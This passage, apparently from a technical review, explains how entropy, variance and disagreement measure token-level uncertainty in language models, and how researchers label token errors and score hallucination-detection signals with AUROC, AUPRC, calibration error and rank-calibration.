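The two formulas give different results when the average is uneven. If two samples give 0.99/0.01 and two give 0.81/0.19, the average is 0.9/0.1 and each class has a variance of 0.0081. The exact disagreement is 0.054, while the weighted sum gives 0.045 and the plain sum only 0.016. The plain sum relies on replacing ln p with p − 1, which is accurate only near p = 1. At p = 0.01, it gives −0.99 instead of −4.61.

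The weighted formula fails in its own way when many improbable tokens are involved. Suppose fifty weight samples are each certain of a different birthday, with a single token per date. Every date has p̄ = 0.02 and a variance of 0.0196, so the formula gives 24.5 nats. The exact disagreement is ln 50, or 3.9. Toure and Stephens supply a check for such cases, the ratio of the next term in the expansion to the one kept:

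ρ = |mean of (p_m − p̄)³| / (3 p̄ Var)

They treat a token's contribution as unreliable when ρ exceeds 0.3, which they describe as a practical limit rather than a universal one. In the birthday example, ρ is 16.

Toure and Stephens found the same pattern in their experiments. On 7,948 test photographs of retinas, which a network sorted into four grades of disease, the weighted sum and the exact disagreement D had a rank correlation of 0.998. On a set of images with 100 classes, about a thousandth of the number in a vocabulary, the weighted sum was too high by 17% with one kind of Bayesian network and by 89% with dropout. They suggest restricting the sum to the most probable classes when there are many, but anyone who has the full distributions can compute D exactly. D is also the sum of one term per token, the mean of p_m(v) ln(p_m(v)/p̄(v)), which is 0.184 for each token in case B.

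The approximation is therefore more useful as an explanation than as a method. Disagreement and per-class variance both measure how far the samples scatter around their average, and differ mainly in the weight they give to improbable tokens. A move from 0.50 to 0.52 and a move from 0.001 to 0.021 add equally to the variance, but the second adds far more to the disagreement. Sale and colleagues consider it an advantage that variance stays the same when all predictions shift by the same amount. Toure and Stephens deliberately give up this property so that rare classes are not lost. Plain variance is the more natural choice for judging whether the chosen token is wrong, because a change of two percentage points in a token's probability changes the risk of error by two percentage points, whatever the starting probability. The weighted version is better when a rare token would do great harm.

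### Reducing a list of variances to one number

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each position has 100,000 variances, which must be reduced to one score to serve as a warning. The simplest score is the variance of the chosen token's probability. It concerns the token that may be wrong, and it takes almost no memory because each weight sample contributes a single probability. However, it can fall as the samples disagree more. If four samples each assign probability 1 to a different birthday, the chosen date has an average probability p̄ of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875. With fifty samples and fifty dates, the variance is 0.0196, about a tenth as much, even though no two samples agree. A low variance for the chosen token is therefore reassuring only if its average probability is high.

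The sum over the vocabulary, which Sale and colleagues use as their overall measure of epistemic uncertainty, avoids this problem. It is 0.75 for the four birthdays and 0.98 for the fifty. Adding up the split for all tokens shows what the sum means:

1 − Σ_v p̄(v)² = mean over m of (1 − Σ_v p_m(v)²) + Σ_v Var(v)

The left side is the chance that two tokens drawn independently from the averaged distribution differ, and the next term is the same chance for two tokens drawn from a single sample. The sum of variances is the difference between these two chances, so it lies between 0 and 1. In case B the chances are 0.5 and 0.18, so the sum is 0.32. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), an earlier paper on these variance measures, also lets users weight the classes by importance before adding their variances.

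Smith and Gal instead define their score as the mean over all classes. This makes little difference with ten image classes, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 the mean in case B would be 0.0000032, and it could never exceed 0.00001. When the vocabulary is fixed, the mean and the sum rank positions identically and so give the same AUROC. But a threshold on the mean does not carry over to a model with a different vocabulary size, and readers may mistake a tiny number for a sign of agreement.

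Other scores use only part of the list. Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026), in *Variance-Gated Ensembles*, argue that disagreement about distant classes is irrelevant when deciding whether to trust a prediction. Their score compares the gap in probability between the two most probable classes with how much those two probabilities vary between samples. For language models, this prevents thousands of improbable tokens from adding noise to the score.

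The choice mattered in a test in which Toure and Stephens let a network refer its most uncertain retinal photographs to a doctor. They measured how often it classified serious disease as harmless among the photographs it kept, averaged over all possible shares kept. Ranking by the summed variances of the two serious grades gave 0.650, which was worse than the 0.604 for predictive entropy. Weighting each variance by 1/(2p̄) before adding reduced the figure to 0.327. The more serious grade had an average probability of only about 0.06, which limited its unweighted variance to a small value. The test used images in four classes, and the gain depended on the samples. With five separately trained networks, ranking by the larger of the two weighted variances gave 0.390, against 0.447 for the unweighted sum.

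### Corrections for a small number of samples

The variance formula above divides by M, which makes the split exact for the samples at hand. Toure and Stephens, like Gillis and colleagues, divide by M − 1 instead, to estimate the variance across all the weight samples the method could have produced. A few samples lie closer to their own average than to the average of that larger population, so dividing by M gives on average only (M − 1)/M of the true variance. Multiplying by M/(M − 1) corrects this. The correction raises the variance in case B from 0.16 to 0.213, and with two samples it doubles the value.

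If every position has the same number of samples, the correction multiplies every variance by the same constant, so it does not affect AUROC. The correction does matter when a user compares results from five samples with results from ten, or reuses an existing threshold. With the corrected variance, the two parts of the split no longer add up to the total (0.09 + 0.213 = 0.303, not 0.25), and the variance can exceed the ceiling. Researchers therefore need to state which divisor they use.

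Disagreement is also too low when samples are few, because its leading term is a variance. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues multiply it by the same factor, but caution that the justification assumes independent draws, which the members of their ensembles are not. For example, suppose half of all possible weight samples give probabilities of 0.9/0.1 and half give 0.1/0.9, so the true disagreement is 0.368. Two random samples differ half the time, giving a disagreement of 0.368, and match half the time, giving zero. The average is 0.184, and doubling it gives the true value.

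Predictive entropy has the same shortfall, but mean sample entropy is correct on average for any M. Five samples capture about 80% of the disagreement on average, and ten capture about 90%. This explains why predictive entropy rose and then levelled off in the dropout tests of Ma and colleagues.

Correction factors like these do not remove the noise in a single estimate. In the example with two random samples, the samples would agree perfectly at half of the positions, although the population is evenly divided. If the probabilities scatter roughly normally, the estimated variance has a typical error of about 70% of its true value with five samples and 20% with fifty. Corrections can also overshoot at individual positions. In case B, adding the corrected disagreement of 0.49 to the mean sample entropy of 0.325 gives 0.82 nats, which exceeds the maximum possible entropy for two tokens.

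### Entropy from counts or a short list

Without access to probabilities, a user can draw N tokens from a fixed model and compute the entropy of their observed frequencies. This estimate is also too low on average, and the expansion used for disagreement gives the size of the error. The observed frequency of a token with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. Inserting this into ½ Σ Var/p gives

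average shortfall ≈ (K − 1) / (2N)

where K is the number of tokens that can occur. With fifty equally likely birthdays and 500 draws, the estimate falls short by about 0.05 nats out of 3.9. The formula applies only when N is large enough for each token to appear several times. Ten draws can never give more than ln 10, or 2.3 nats, however many dates are possible. In a real vocabulary most tokens are so improbable that they never appear, and K is then of little use for correcting the estimate.

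When a provider lists the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, a common-sense approach is to treat all the others as one additional token with the remaining probability r:

H₂₀ = −Σ over the top 20 of p(v) ln p(v) − r ln r

This is a lower bound on the true entropy because it omits r times the entropy within the remainder. The omission matters little when r is close to zero. For fifty equally likely birthdays, however, the top 20 account for only 40% of the probability, so H₂₀ is 1.87 nats, while the true entropy is 3.91.

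The error can reverse the ranking of positions by entropy. H₂₀ is highest, at 3.04 nats, when the 20 tokens and the remainder are equally likely, and it falls as more probability moves outside the list. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely, r is 0.98 and the true entropy is 6.9 nats, but H₂₀ is only 0.16 nats, close to the value for the confident prediction in case C. A large r is therefore worth treating as a warning even when H₂₀ is low.

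Truncation causes another problem with several weight samples, because each sample has its own top 20 tokens. A token may be on one list and missing from the next, so the remainder covers different tokens in different samples. The solution is to average the full distributions first, choose the 20 tokens with the highest p̄, and group the same remaining tokens in every sample. Grouping can lower the disagreement but never raise it, because it hides any differences within the remainder.

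### Variance from a Dirichlet distribution

Some models describe their own uncertainty about a distribution in a single pass, without weight samples. They output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of probabilities. It has one positive number α_k for each class k. With α₀ as the sum of these numbers, the mean and variance are

p̄_k = α_k / α₀

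Var(p_k) = p̄_k(1 − p̄_k) / (α₀ + 1)

The total α₀ thus determines what share of the ceiling the variance reaches. If both classes have α = 1, the mean is 0.5 and the variance 0.083. If both have α = 50, the mean is unchanged but the variance drops to 0.0025. Disagreement also has an exact formula, because the mean entropy of lists drawn from a Dirichlet is

ψ(α₀ + 1) − Σ_k p̄_k ψ(α_k + 1)

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. For α = 1 and 1 this is 0.5, which leaves a disagreement of 0.193. Ulmer (2024), in *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing*, derives the expected entropy and the mutual information for such networks.

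An ordinary language model does not provide α₀. Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor and leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so ordinary training gives their sum no meaning. Developers have to train a model to provide α₀. *Neural Bayesian Sequential Routing* (Huang, 2026) builds on evidential deep learning, in which the network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence e_k for each class and sets α_k = e_k + 1. When there is no evidence for any class, every α equals one, which represents "I do not know".

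This rule makes the variance almost useless as an absolute number when the vocabulary is large. Since every α_k is at least one, α₀ is at least K, and the variance cannot exceed p̄(1 − p̄)/(K + 1). For two classes the maximum is 0.083, so the model could not produce the variance of 0.16 in case B, which requires α values of about 0.28. For 100,000 tokens the maximum is 0.0000025, however uncertain the prediction is.

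The Dirichlet also makes every class's variance the same fraction of its ceiling. Suppose all weight samples give "Berlin" 0.5, but half give "Bonn" 0.4 and "Paris" 0.1 and the other half do the reverse. The variance is zero for "Berlin" and 0.0225 for the other two. No Dirichlet can reproduce this, because if the variance is positive for "Bonn", it must also be positive for "Berlin". Toure and Stephens consider this assumption too strong for real networks. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) relaxes it by using a broader family of distributions with additional parameters, and computes the same per-class split from that family.

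### Variance from the gradient

Another route works with a finished model and requires no special training. If the weights θ change only slightly, the probability of a token changes almost linearly, at a rate given by its gradient g, the list of derivatives of p with respect to every weight. The variance of the probability is then

Var(p) ≈ gᵀ Σ g

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the weights. For a model with billions of weights this matrix is far too large to compute. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, replace it with σ² times the identity matrix, which amounts to assuming that every weight is equally uncertain and that their errors are uncorrelated. The formula becomes

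Var(p) ≈ σ² ‖g‖²

the squared length of the gradient times a constant. One forward pass gives p, and one backward pass gives g. For the aleatoric part they use p(1 − p) from the ordinary prediction.

Grünefeld and colleagues defend the assumption mainly by pointing to problems with the alternatives. A better covariance matrix requires the original training data, which developers of language models rarely release, and substitute data can distort the result. They trained a small language model to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics and measured curvature on posts from only one broad area, such as science or computing. The resulting estimates were too low for posts from that area. The identity matrix gave a ranking of posts closer to that from a matrix based on all areas than any of these substitutes did, with a rank correlation of 0.979 against 0.920 to 0.962. They also argue that most directions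 in large networks have almost no curvature, so the usual numerical stabilisation makes even a carefully estimated matrix resemble the identity.

By this argument, the identity matrix is safer than a biased substitute, but the weights may not be equally uncertain. As with random noise of a fixed scale, any difference in estimated variance between a familiar fact and an unfamiliar one can come only from the gradient. In tests on small artificial problems, the rank correlation between these estimates and variances from a sampling method that needs much more computation ranged from 0.44 to 0.99.

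The constant σ² is unknown, and Grünefeld and colleagues set it to one. This preserves the ranking of positions but gives the result an arbitrary scale. The result can exceed p(1 − p), and adding it to the aleatoric part gives a meaningful total only if someone first chooses σ² using separate data.

The squared gradient still fails to detect confident errors. With two tokens, the squared gradient of one token's probability p is p²(1 − p)² times the squared gradient of the gap between their logits. If the logits are equally sensitive in both cases, it is therefore about 160 times smaller at p = 0.98 than at p = 0.5. The variance under small random noise shrinks by the same factor.

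The amount of computation also depends on whether the user wants a variance for each token or one for the whole answer. Computing a separate variance for every token in a 1,000-token answer takes 1,000 backward passes, which may be slower than rescoring the text with five weight samples. Grünefeld and colleagues instead take the gradient of the average probability of all the tokens in an answer. This requires only one backward pass and includes correlations between tokens, but it gives a single number for the whole answer, which can't be used to locate an error.

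## Deciding which tokens are errors and scoring a warning signal

Entropy and variance can be computed from the model alone, but testing them as warnings also requires labeling which tokens are wrong. Researchers do this in several ways, and the meaning of "error rate" depends on the method. They also need a score for how well the warnings match the labels, and every common score leaves something out.

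### What counts as a wrong token

The easiest way to label errors is to use existing text. A model reads part of a passage and predicts the next token, and the prediction counts as an error if the model's most probable token differs from the one in the passage. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaDec*, ran nine open-weight models over reference solutions to 164 programming problems and obtained roughly 130,000 to 180,000 predictions per model. They recorded the rank of the reference token, which is one plus the number of tokens with a higher probability, instead of a yes-or-no label. *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (2026), which studies models that reconstruct source code from compiled programs, uses the same rank.

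This label counts valid alternatives as errors. If a diary continues "Next we took the train to" with "Leeds" and the model prefers "London", the model is marked wrong, although no reader would object to "London". A model that correctly spreads its probability over fifty equally likely cities is marked wrong 98% of the time. Its entropy is also high there, so entropy scores well as a predictor of these mismatches. A good result under this label can therefore come entirely from aleatoric uncertainty.

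The answer letters in multiple-choice questions have no synonyms. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the usual set-up, in which the prompt makes the model give its answer as its first token, so evaluators can read off the probability of the correct letter without sampling. These labels are unambiguous, but they do not suit questions for which the model must first write out its reasoning. They also cover only one position per question, so evaluators can learn little from them about entropy in the middle of a paragraph.

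For longer texts, annotators can mark the false parts. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) did this for 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, each with an existing list of true and false facts. They had GPT-4o match the facts to the words and corrected the result by hand. In the sentence "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", for example, the date is right and the place is wrong. Of the 18,785 words and short phrases, 15% were false.

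A span marked as an error may contain only one wrong token. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, found that entropy separated the first token of a false span from correct tokens with an AUROC of almost 0.8, while later tokens in the span scored barely above 0.5. Once a model has written "Ramos", for example, "Mejia" is easy to predict. The AUROC over a whole span is the average over its tokens, so a seven-token span with 0.80 on the first token and 0.52 on the others averages 0.56, and the same signal looks useful if only the first token is labeled an error but nearly useless if all seven are.

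Annotation is also subjective, and using strong models as annotators does not fully solve that problem. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5 and o3 mark errors in mathematical solutions and averaged their labels. GPT-5 scored only 84% to 88% against the averaged labels, which it had helped produce, on F1, a measure of overlap that reaches 100% when two sets of labels match exactly.

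Programs allow a firmer judgment of errors because they either pass their tests or fail. He et al. compared the structure of 46 failed programs with reference solutions, had a person check each difference, and marked the earliest token where the logic diverged. In one case, that token was a ">" where the solution had ">=". They ignored differences in variable names and accepted valid alternative implementations. This method labels 46 of 2,935 tokens (1.6%) as errors, but it counts any later mistake in the same program as correct.

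Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, instead define errors by their repair. They had two stronger models try to fix each failed program, kept the fixes that passed the tests, and chose the one that changed the fewest lines. Tokens changed by this fix count as wrong, so the labels depend on which repair is used. For GPT-4o's failures on one set of short problems, the models' fixes changed 18% of a program's tokens on average. When neither model found a fix, Gros and Devanbu compared the program with a reference solution, which changed 71%. On another set, which had no reference solutions, they had to discard 401 of 694 failed programs, so the failures hardest to repair are missing from the data.

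Ravanbakhsh and colleagues do not label tokens as right or wrong at all. At each position, they measure how far a model's prediction q is from the prediction p_ref of a stronger reference model:

KL(p_ref ‖ q) = Σ_v p_ref(v) ln(p_ref(v) / q(v))

The divergence is zero if both models spread their probability evenly over the same fifty cities. It is ln 50, or 3.9 nats, if the reference is certain of a birthday to which the smaller model gives a probability of 1/50. This target therefore separates harmless spread from missing knowledge, which a comparison with real text does not. However, it treats the reference model's predictions as the truth, so any misconception that the two models share is not counted as an error, and the estimates change with the choice of reference. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B as the reference for smaller Qwen models. Because the target is a number, they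 test a signal by its rank correlation with the divergence instead of by AUROC.

Finally, researchers can judge the finished answer as a whole. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) labels each program by whether it passes its tests. This is often what users care about, but it doesn't identify which tokens are wrong. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) points out that one flipped operator can break an entire program. If that program has 200 tokens, marking them all as errors mislabels 199 of them.

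Researchers often grade answers in ordinary prose by their similarity to a reference answer, so they must also choose a cut-off for counting an answer as correct. In *Uncertainty in Language Models*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) varied this cut-off for GPT-3.5's answers to trivia questions. The improbability of the answer's wording was the worst of several warning signals when the cut-off was below 0.2 and the best when it was above 0.8.

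### AUROC, AUPRC and the base rate

AUROC measures how well a warning signal ranks errors above correct tokens, regardless of how common errors are. This makes it convenient for comparing datasets, but it does not show users what fraction of flagged tokens are errors.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 tokens are wrong, and that a threshold flags 60% of the errors and 10% of the correct tokens. It then flags 30 errors and 95 correct tokens, so only 24% of the flagged tokens are errors. The 875 unflagged tokens still contain 20 errors, an error rate of 2.3%, compared with 5% among all tokens. If the warning had only two levels, flagged and not flagged, its AUROC would be 0.75.

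The base rate, meaning the share of all tokens that are wrong, determines how often a flag is right. With the same threshold behaviour, the results per 1,000 tokens are:

| Wrong tokens | Errors flagged | False alarms | Total flagged | Share of flagged tokens that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 | 98 | 108 | 9% |
| 50 | 30 | 95 | 125 | 24% |
| 150 | 90 | 85 | 175 | 51% |
| 500 | 300 | 50 | 350 | 86% |

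All four rows have the same AUROC. The top row has about the base rate that He and colleagues found in code, and the third row has the base rate in the biographies.

Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are wrong, and recall is the share of errors that are flagged. Lowering the threshold for flagging a token raises recall and usually lowers precision. AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. Random guessing scores the base rate of errors instead of 0.5.

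In tests by Yeh and colleagues, the entropy of Llama3-8B had an AUROC of 0.57 and an AUPRC of 0.18 on the biographies. Guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.15. At the threshold with the best F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, entropy caught 86% of the false entities with a precision of 17%, which implies that it flagged about three quarters of everything. Yeh and colleagues prefer AUPRC because it gives no credit for leaving correct tokens unflagged, many of which are obviously correct prepositions and conjunctions.

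AUPRC values are not comparable across datasets with different base rates. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) tests detectors of false spans in 14 languages. For one baseline that uses only token probabilities, average precision (a common estimate of AUPRC) ranges from 31% in German to 66% in Finnish. Some of that gap could come from differences in the share of false text rather than in how well the signal detects it.

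AUROC and AUPRC depend only on the order of the scores, so neither measures how likely a token with a given entropy is to be wrong.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram tests stated probabilities of being correct. It sorts predictions into bins by their stated probability and plots the share that were correct in each bin against the average probability stated there. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

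ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

*Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) tested how well language models predict the next likes of social media users in Luxembourg. A model with 8 billion parameters had a large gap between confidence and accuracy. It was right 54% of the time, but its average confidence was 0.75 when it was right and almost as high when it was wrong. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.20.

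A low ECE does not make a signal informative, since a signal can achieve it by always giving the dataset's average accuracy, as *CALIBER* (2026) warns. Gros and Devanbu saw this when they used GPT-4o's token probabilities to predict which tokens a patch would change. The raw probabilities had an ECE of 0.24. Platt scaling, which passes each score through an S-shaped curve with two parameters fitted to labelled data, reduced the ECE to 0.00, but only because it moved nearly all the predictions close to the base rate.

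The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), helps expose such cases. Gros and Devanbu convert it into a skill score, which is 0 for always stating the base rate and 1 for perfect predictions. The token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.61 and, after scaling, a skill score of 0.02.

ECE also depends on how the bins are chosen, because overconfidence and underconfidence within one bin cancel out. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) adds that researchers usually compute ECE for language models using only the most probable token, so it doesn't measure whether the other tokens' probabilities are accurate.

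A more basic obstacle is that entropy and variance are not probabilities, so subtracting an entropy of 3.9 nats from an accuracy makes no sense. Dividing that entropy by 10.8 nats, the maximum for a vocabulary of 50,000, gives 0.36, but this is not a 36% chance of error. A variance of 0.16 does not mean a 16% error rate either. The divided weight samples in case B had this variance, and their average prediction, if calibrated, is wrong half the time.

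Calibration error therefore applies to entropy and variance only after a mapping has turned them into error rates. The simplest mapping is a table of past errors. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, drew up such tables for models that write image captions. They judged by hand whether each of 400 verbs per model suited the picture, and grouped the verbs by entropy. For one model, the results were:

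| Entropy of the verb | Unsuitable verbs |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.8 | 0% |
| 0.8 to 1.6 | 2.9% |
| 1.6 to 2.4 | 1.9% |
| 2.4 to 3.2 | 12.8% |
| 3.2 to 4.0 | 17.2% |
| Above 4.0 | 25.5% |

This table converts an entropy of 3.0 into a predicted error rate of 12.8%, and ECE can measure how closely such predictions match the observed error rates on new captions. Risk–coverage curves and target calibration error, which evaluate rules for abstaining, also become useful then.

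*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) avoids the mapping by comparing average entropy with average surprise at the real next token, both measured in nats. But agreement between the two averages does not show how often the model's tokens are wrong.

### Rank-calibration

Huang and colleagues propose a test that works on entropy and variance as they are. A score is rank-calibrated if a higher value always goes with a higher average error rate. Let e(u) be the error rate among tokens with score u, and let U and U′ be the scores of two randomly chosen tokens. The rank-calibration error is

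RCE = mean over U of |P(e(U′) ≤ e(U)) − P(U′ ≤ U)|

The two probabilities are a token's percentile by error rate and its percentile by score. If both rank the tokens in the same order, the error is zero. If the score carries no information, e(u) is the same for every token. The first probability is then always 1, the second is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average gap between them is 0.5.

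In practice, Huang and colleagues sort the scores into bins of equal size and compare each bin's rank by score with its rank by error rate. In the table of verbs, only the second and third bins are out of order, each by one place out of a possible five. If the bins were equal in size, RCE would be (0.2 + 0.2)/6, or 0.07. Even this small mismatch may be noise, because the two bins' error rates are consistent with one unsuitable verb among 34 in one bin and one among 52 in the other.

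Huang and colleagues prove that when the only labels are right and wrong, an order-preserving mapping can always turn a rank-calibrated score into a calibrated probability. They also show that ECE and RCE can otherwise take almost any combination of values, so neither can replace the other.

Rank-calibration doesn't measure the size of differences in error rate. A signal whose error rate rises from 4.9% at the lowest scores to 5.1% at the highest has an RCE of zero, as does one whose error rate rises from 0% to 100%. AUROC distinguishes these two cases. RCE is also hard to estimate when errors are rare. With 20 bins and 50 errors, the average bin holds between two and three errors, and chance largely determines their order by error rate. For a useless signal, the order of the bins would be random, and the expected RCE would be about 0.35 instead of 0.5.

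### Controls for a fair test

The data used to choose a threshold or fit a mapping must be separate from the data used to test it. Yeh and colleagues report the best F1 over all thresholds, which means choosing the threshold on the test data, so their figures are upper limits on what a user could expect. *When Models Lie, We Learn* sets a threshold for each language on validation data. Gros and Devanbu use five-fold cross-validation, fitting their scaling on 80% of the data and testing it on the other 20% each time. All tokens from one text should stay on the same side of the split, because tokens from one answer share a topic and often an error.

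A stricter test uses a different kind of data from the training data. Gros and Devanbu also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts errors from a network's internal values. On lines of code written by GPT-4o, the probe's skill score was 0.17 when its training data included all four sets of problems. When they left the tested set out of the training data, the score ranged from −0.47 to 0.06.

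Intervals must allow for dependence between tokens, because the usual standard error assumes that observations are independent. Miller's clustered standard error adds a term for each pair of observations from the same group, and the term is larger when the two tend to be right or wrong together. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the usual one, so the questions gave only as much information as about 1,000 independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. The software library *evalci* (2026) computes clustered intervals.

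The easiest way to estimate the uncertainty in an AUROC is to resample. The researcher draws whole texts at random with replacement, recalculates AUROC, repeats this at least a thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of results. The width of this range depends more on the number of errors than on the number of tokens. With 46 errors and 2,889 correct tokens, an AUROC of 0.80 would have a margin of about ±0.08 even if all the tokens were independent. To compare two signals, the researcher should calculate both AUROCs on each resample and look at the difference, because texts that are hard for one signal are usually hard for the other.

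Token type can make a signal look better than it is. In the biographies, 34% of nouns and 36% of numbers were false, but only 12% of prepositions and similar words. In a text made up equally of nouns and prepositions with these error rates, a signal that only recognised nouns would have an AUROC of 0.66, which is higher than entropy achieved on the biographies. Position can have the same effect, since the error rate was 9% in the first six words of a sentence and 36% in the last six. In code, He and colleagues found 87% of errors at the start of a line, where a program can often continue in many ways and entropy tends to be high anyway. Comparing errors with correct tokens of the same type and position controls for both effects. *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* reports separate results for identifiers, keywords, literals, operators and punctuation.

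Answer length has a similar effect. Longer answers give more chances for error, and any score that sums entropy over tokens also grows with length, so errors and scores can rise together even if entropy is unrelated to errors. Comparing answers of similar length removes most of this effect. For single tokens, Snel and Oh calculate AUROC both over all responses together and within each response. Differences between easy and hard responses can raise the pooled AUROC, while the within-response AUROC measures whether the signal locates the error. In their data, the within-response AUROC varied widely between responses.

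The last control is the probability of the chosen token, which a single ordinary run already provides. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) includes both entropy and the negative logarithm of this probability among its baselines. On the biographies, the negative log probability had an AUROC of 0.57 and an AUPRC of 0.17, compared with 0.57 and 0.18 for entropy, so calculating entropy over the whole vocabulary helped very little. Variance requires several weight samples, so it is worth computing only if, among tokens with the same probability and similar entropy, those with high variance are wrong more often.

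## How well entropy tracks errors at single tokens

In a fully calibrated model, each token comes next as often as predicted, so if the most probable token has probability max p, it is wrong with probability 1 − max p. No other score computed from the same distribution can rank these errors better, because 1 − max p is the error rate itself. Entropy tracks the error rate only roughly and can rank a prediction as riskier when it is less likely to be wrong. An even split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.693 nats and an error rate of 50%. Putting 0.9 on one token and spreading the other 0.1 evenly over 1,000 tokens gives a higher entropy, 1.016 nats, but an error rate of only 10%. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which proposes a training method for reasoning models, also objects that a long flat tail of improbable tokens increases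 entropy even when the next token is clear.

We can work out how loose the relation is. For a given entropy H, the error rate is highest when as few tokens as possible share the probability evenly. It is lowest when one token dominates and the entire rest of the vocabulary shares the remainder evenly. That lowest rate, e, comes from Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, and solves

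H = −e ln e − (1 − e) ln(1 − e) + e ln(V − 1)

where V is the size of the vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens, the limits are:

| Entropy (nats) | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.6% | 2% |
| 0.69 | 4.4% | 50% |
| 1.10 | 7.3% | 67% |
| 3.00 | 21.5% | 95% |

Entropy near zero therefore guarantees a low error rate in a calibrated model, but at 1.1 nats a prediction can be anything from fairly safe to probably wrong. An error here means only that the predicted token differs from the next token in the text. If most texts repeat a misconception, a calibrated model will repeat it at low entropy, which counts as correct in the table.

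### Code, facts and multiple-choice letters

Xiao and Wang tested entropy against real errors before today's chatbots existed. They found more unsuitable verbs at higher entropies in image captions, and they studied the same relationship in systems that turn tables of data into sentences. They also modified beam search, a decoder that extends several partial sentences at once and keeps the best, to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each candidate's score. They found that lowering uncertainty in this way can reduce hallucination.

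The clearest figures for code come from He and colleagues, who marked the token where the logic first went wrong in 46 failed programs. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's median single-pass entropy was 1.26 nats at these tokens and 0.03 at the other 2,889. The middle half of the values ran from 0.63 to 2.01 nats at the errors and from 0.003 to 0.34 elsewhere, with no overlap.

These quartiles let us estimate error rates above and below an entropy threshold. A threshold of 0.34 nats flags a quarter of the other tokens, about 720, and at least three quarters of the errors. About 5% of the flagged tokens are then errors, compared with at most about 0.5% of the rest. Most flags are false alarms because first errors are so rare. Part of the difference in error rates reflects position, since most of the errors were at the start of a line and He and colleagues compared them with tokens from anywhere in the programs.

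In the larger test, on reference solutions, the rank correlation between entropy and the rank of the correct token ranged from 0.46 to 0.52 across nine models. In each of the three model families tested at more than one size, the correlation was slightly lower for larger models. For example, it fell from 0.525 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.488 for the largest. Entropy thresholds also did not transfer between models. About 13% of the smallest Qwen3 model's predictions had an entropy above 1.2 nats, compared with less than 10% for every other model.

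He and colleagues therefore fit a separate threshold for each model by logistic regression. When entropy exceeds the threshold, their decoder pauses, tries short continuations of the leading candidates and keeps the token whose continuation scores best. It paused at 6.75% of steps on average and raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by up to 20.9 percentage points over greedy decoding. Entropy suits this use because a false alarm only adds some computation, but it would be much less helpful to a programmer who had to inspect every flagged token.

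False facts in long answers are harder to detect. For *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, researchers had Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B answer questions that called for many names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each of these items and labelled it as supported or not. The researchers scored each item by the highest entropy among its tokens. For comparison, they trained linear probes on about 25,000 responses from several models. They also tested both signals on medical questions (HealthBench), short trivia questions (TriviaQA) and mathematical solutions (MATH), where they scored the whole solution by its highest token. The AUROCs were:

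| Test | Entropy, 8B model | Entropy, 70B model | Linear probe, 8B model | Linear probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Long medical answers | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Mathematical solutions | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Entropy detected errors very well on trivia questions, where it beat the linear probe for the smaller model. On long factual answers, an entropy threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the true items caught only about 30% of the false ones, while the linear probes caught 59% and 65%. The likely reason is that entropy on a trivia question reflects only uncertainty about the answer, while in a long answer it also reflects how many things the model could mention. If the model could name any of a dozen court cases, entropy is high at the start of the name even when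 the case it names is real.

The chosen token's negative log probability did about as well as entropy on the long answers, with AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.71 on the factual ones. Summing over the whole vocabulary, as entropy does, brought no improvement there or on the biographies that Yeh and colleagues used. Entropy did even worse on those biographies, but it was computed with Llama on text that ChatGPT had written.

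Entropy also separated true from false less well for the 70B model than for the 8B model in all four tests. Perhaps the larger model has fewer gaps in its knowledge, so confident mistakes make up more of its errors. But the two models also differ in training, so size may not be the cause.

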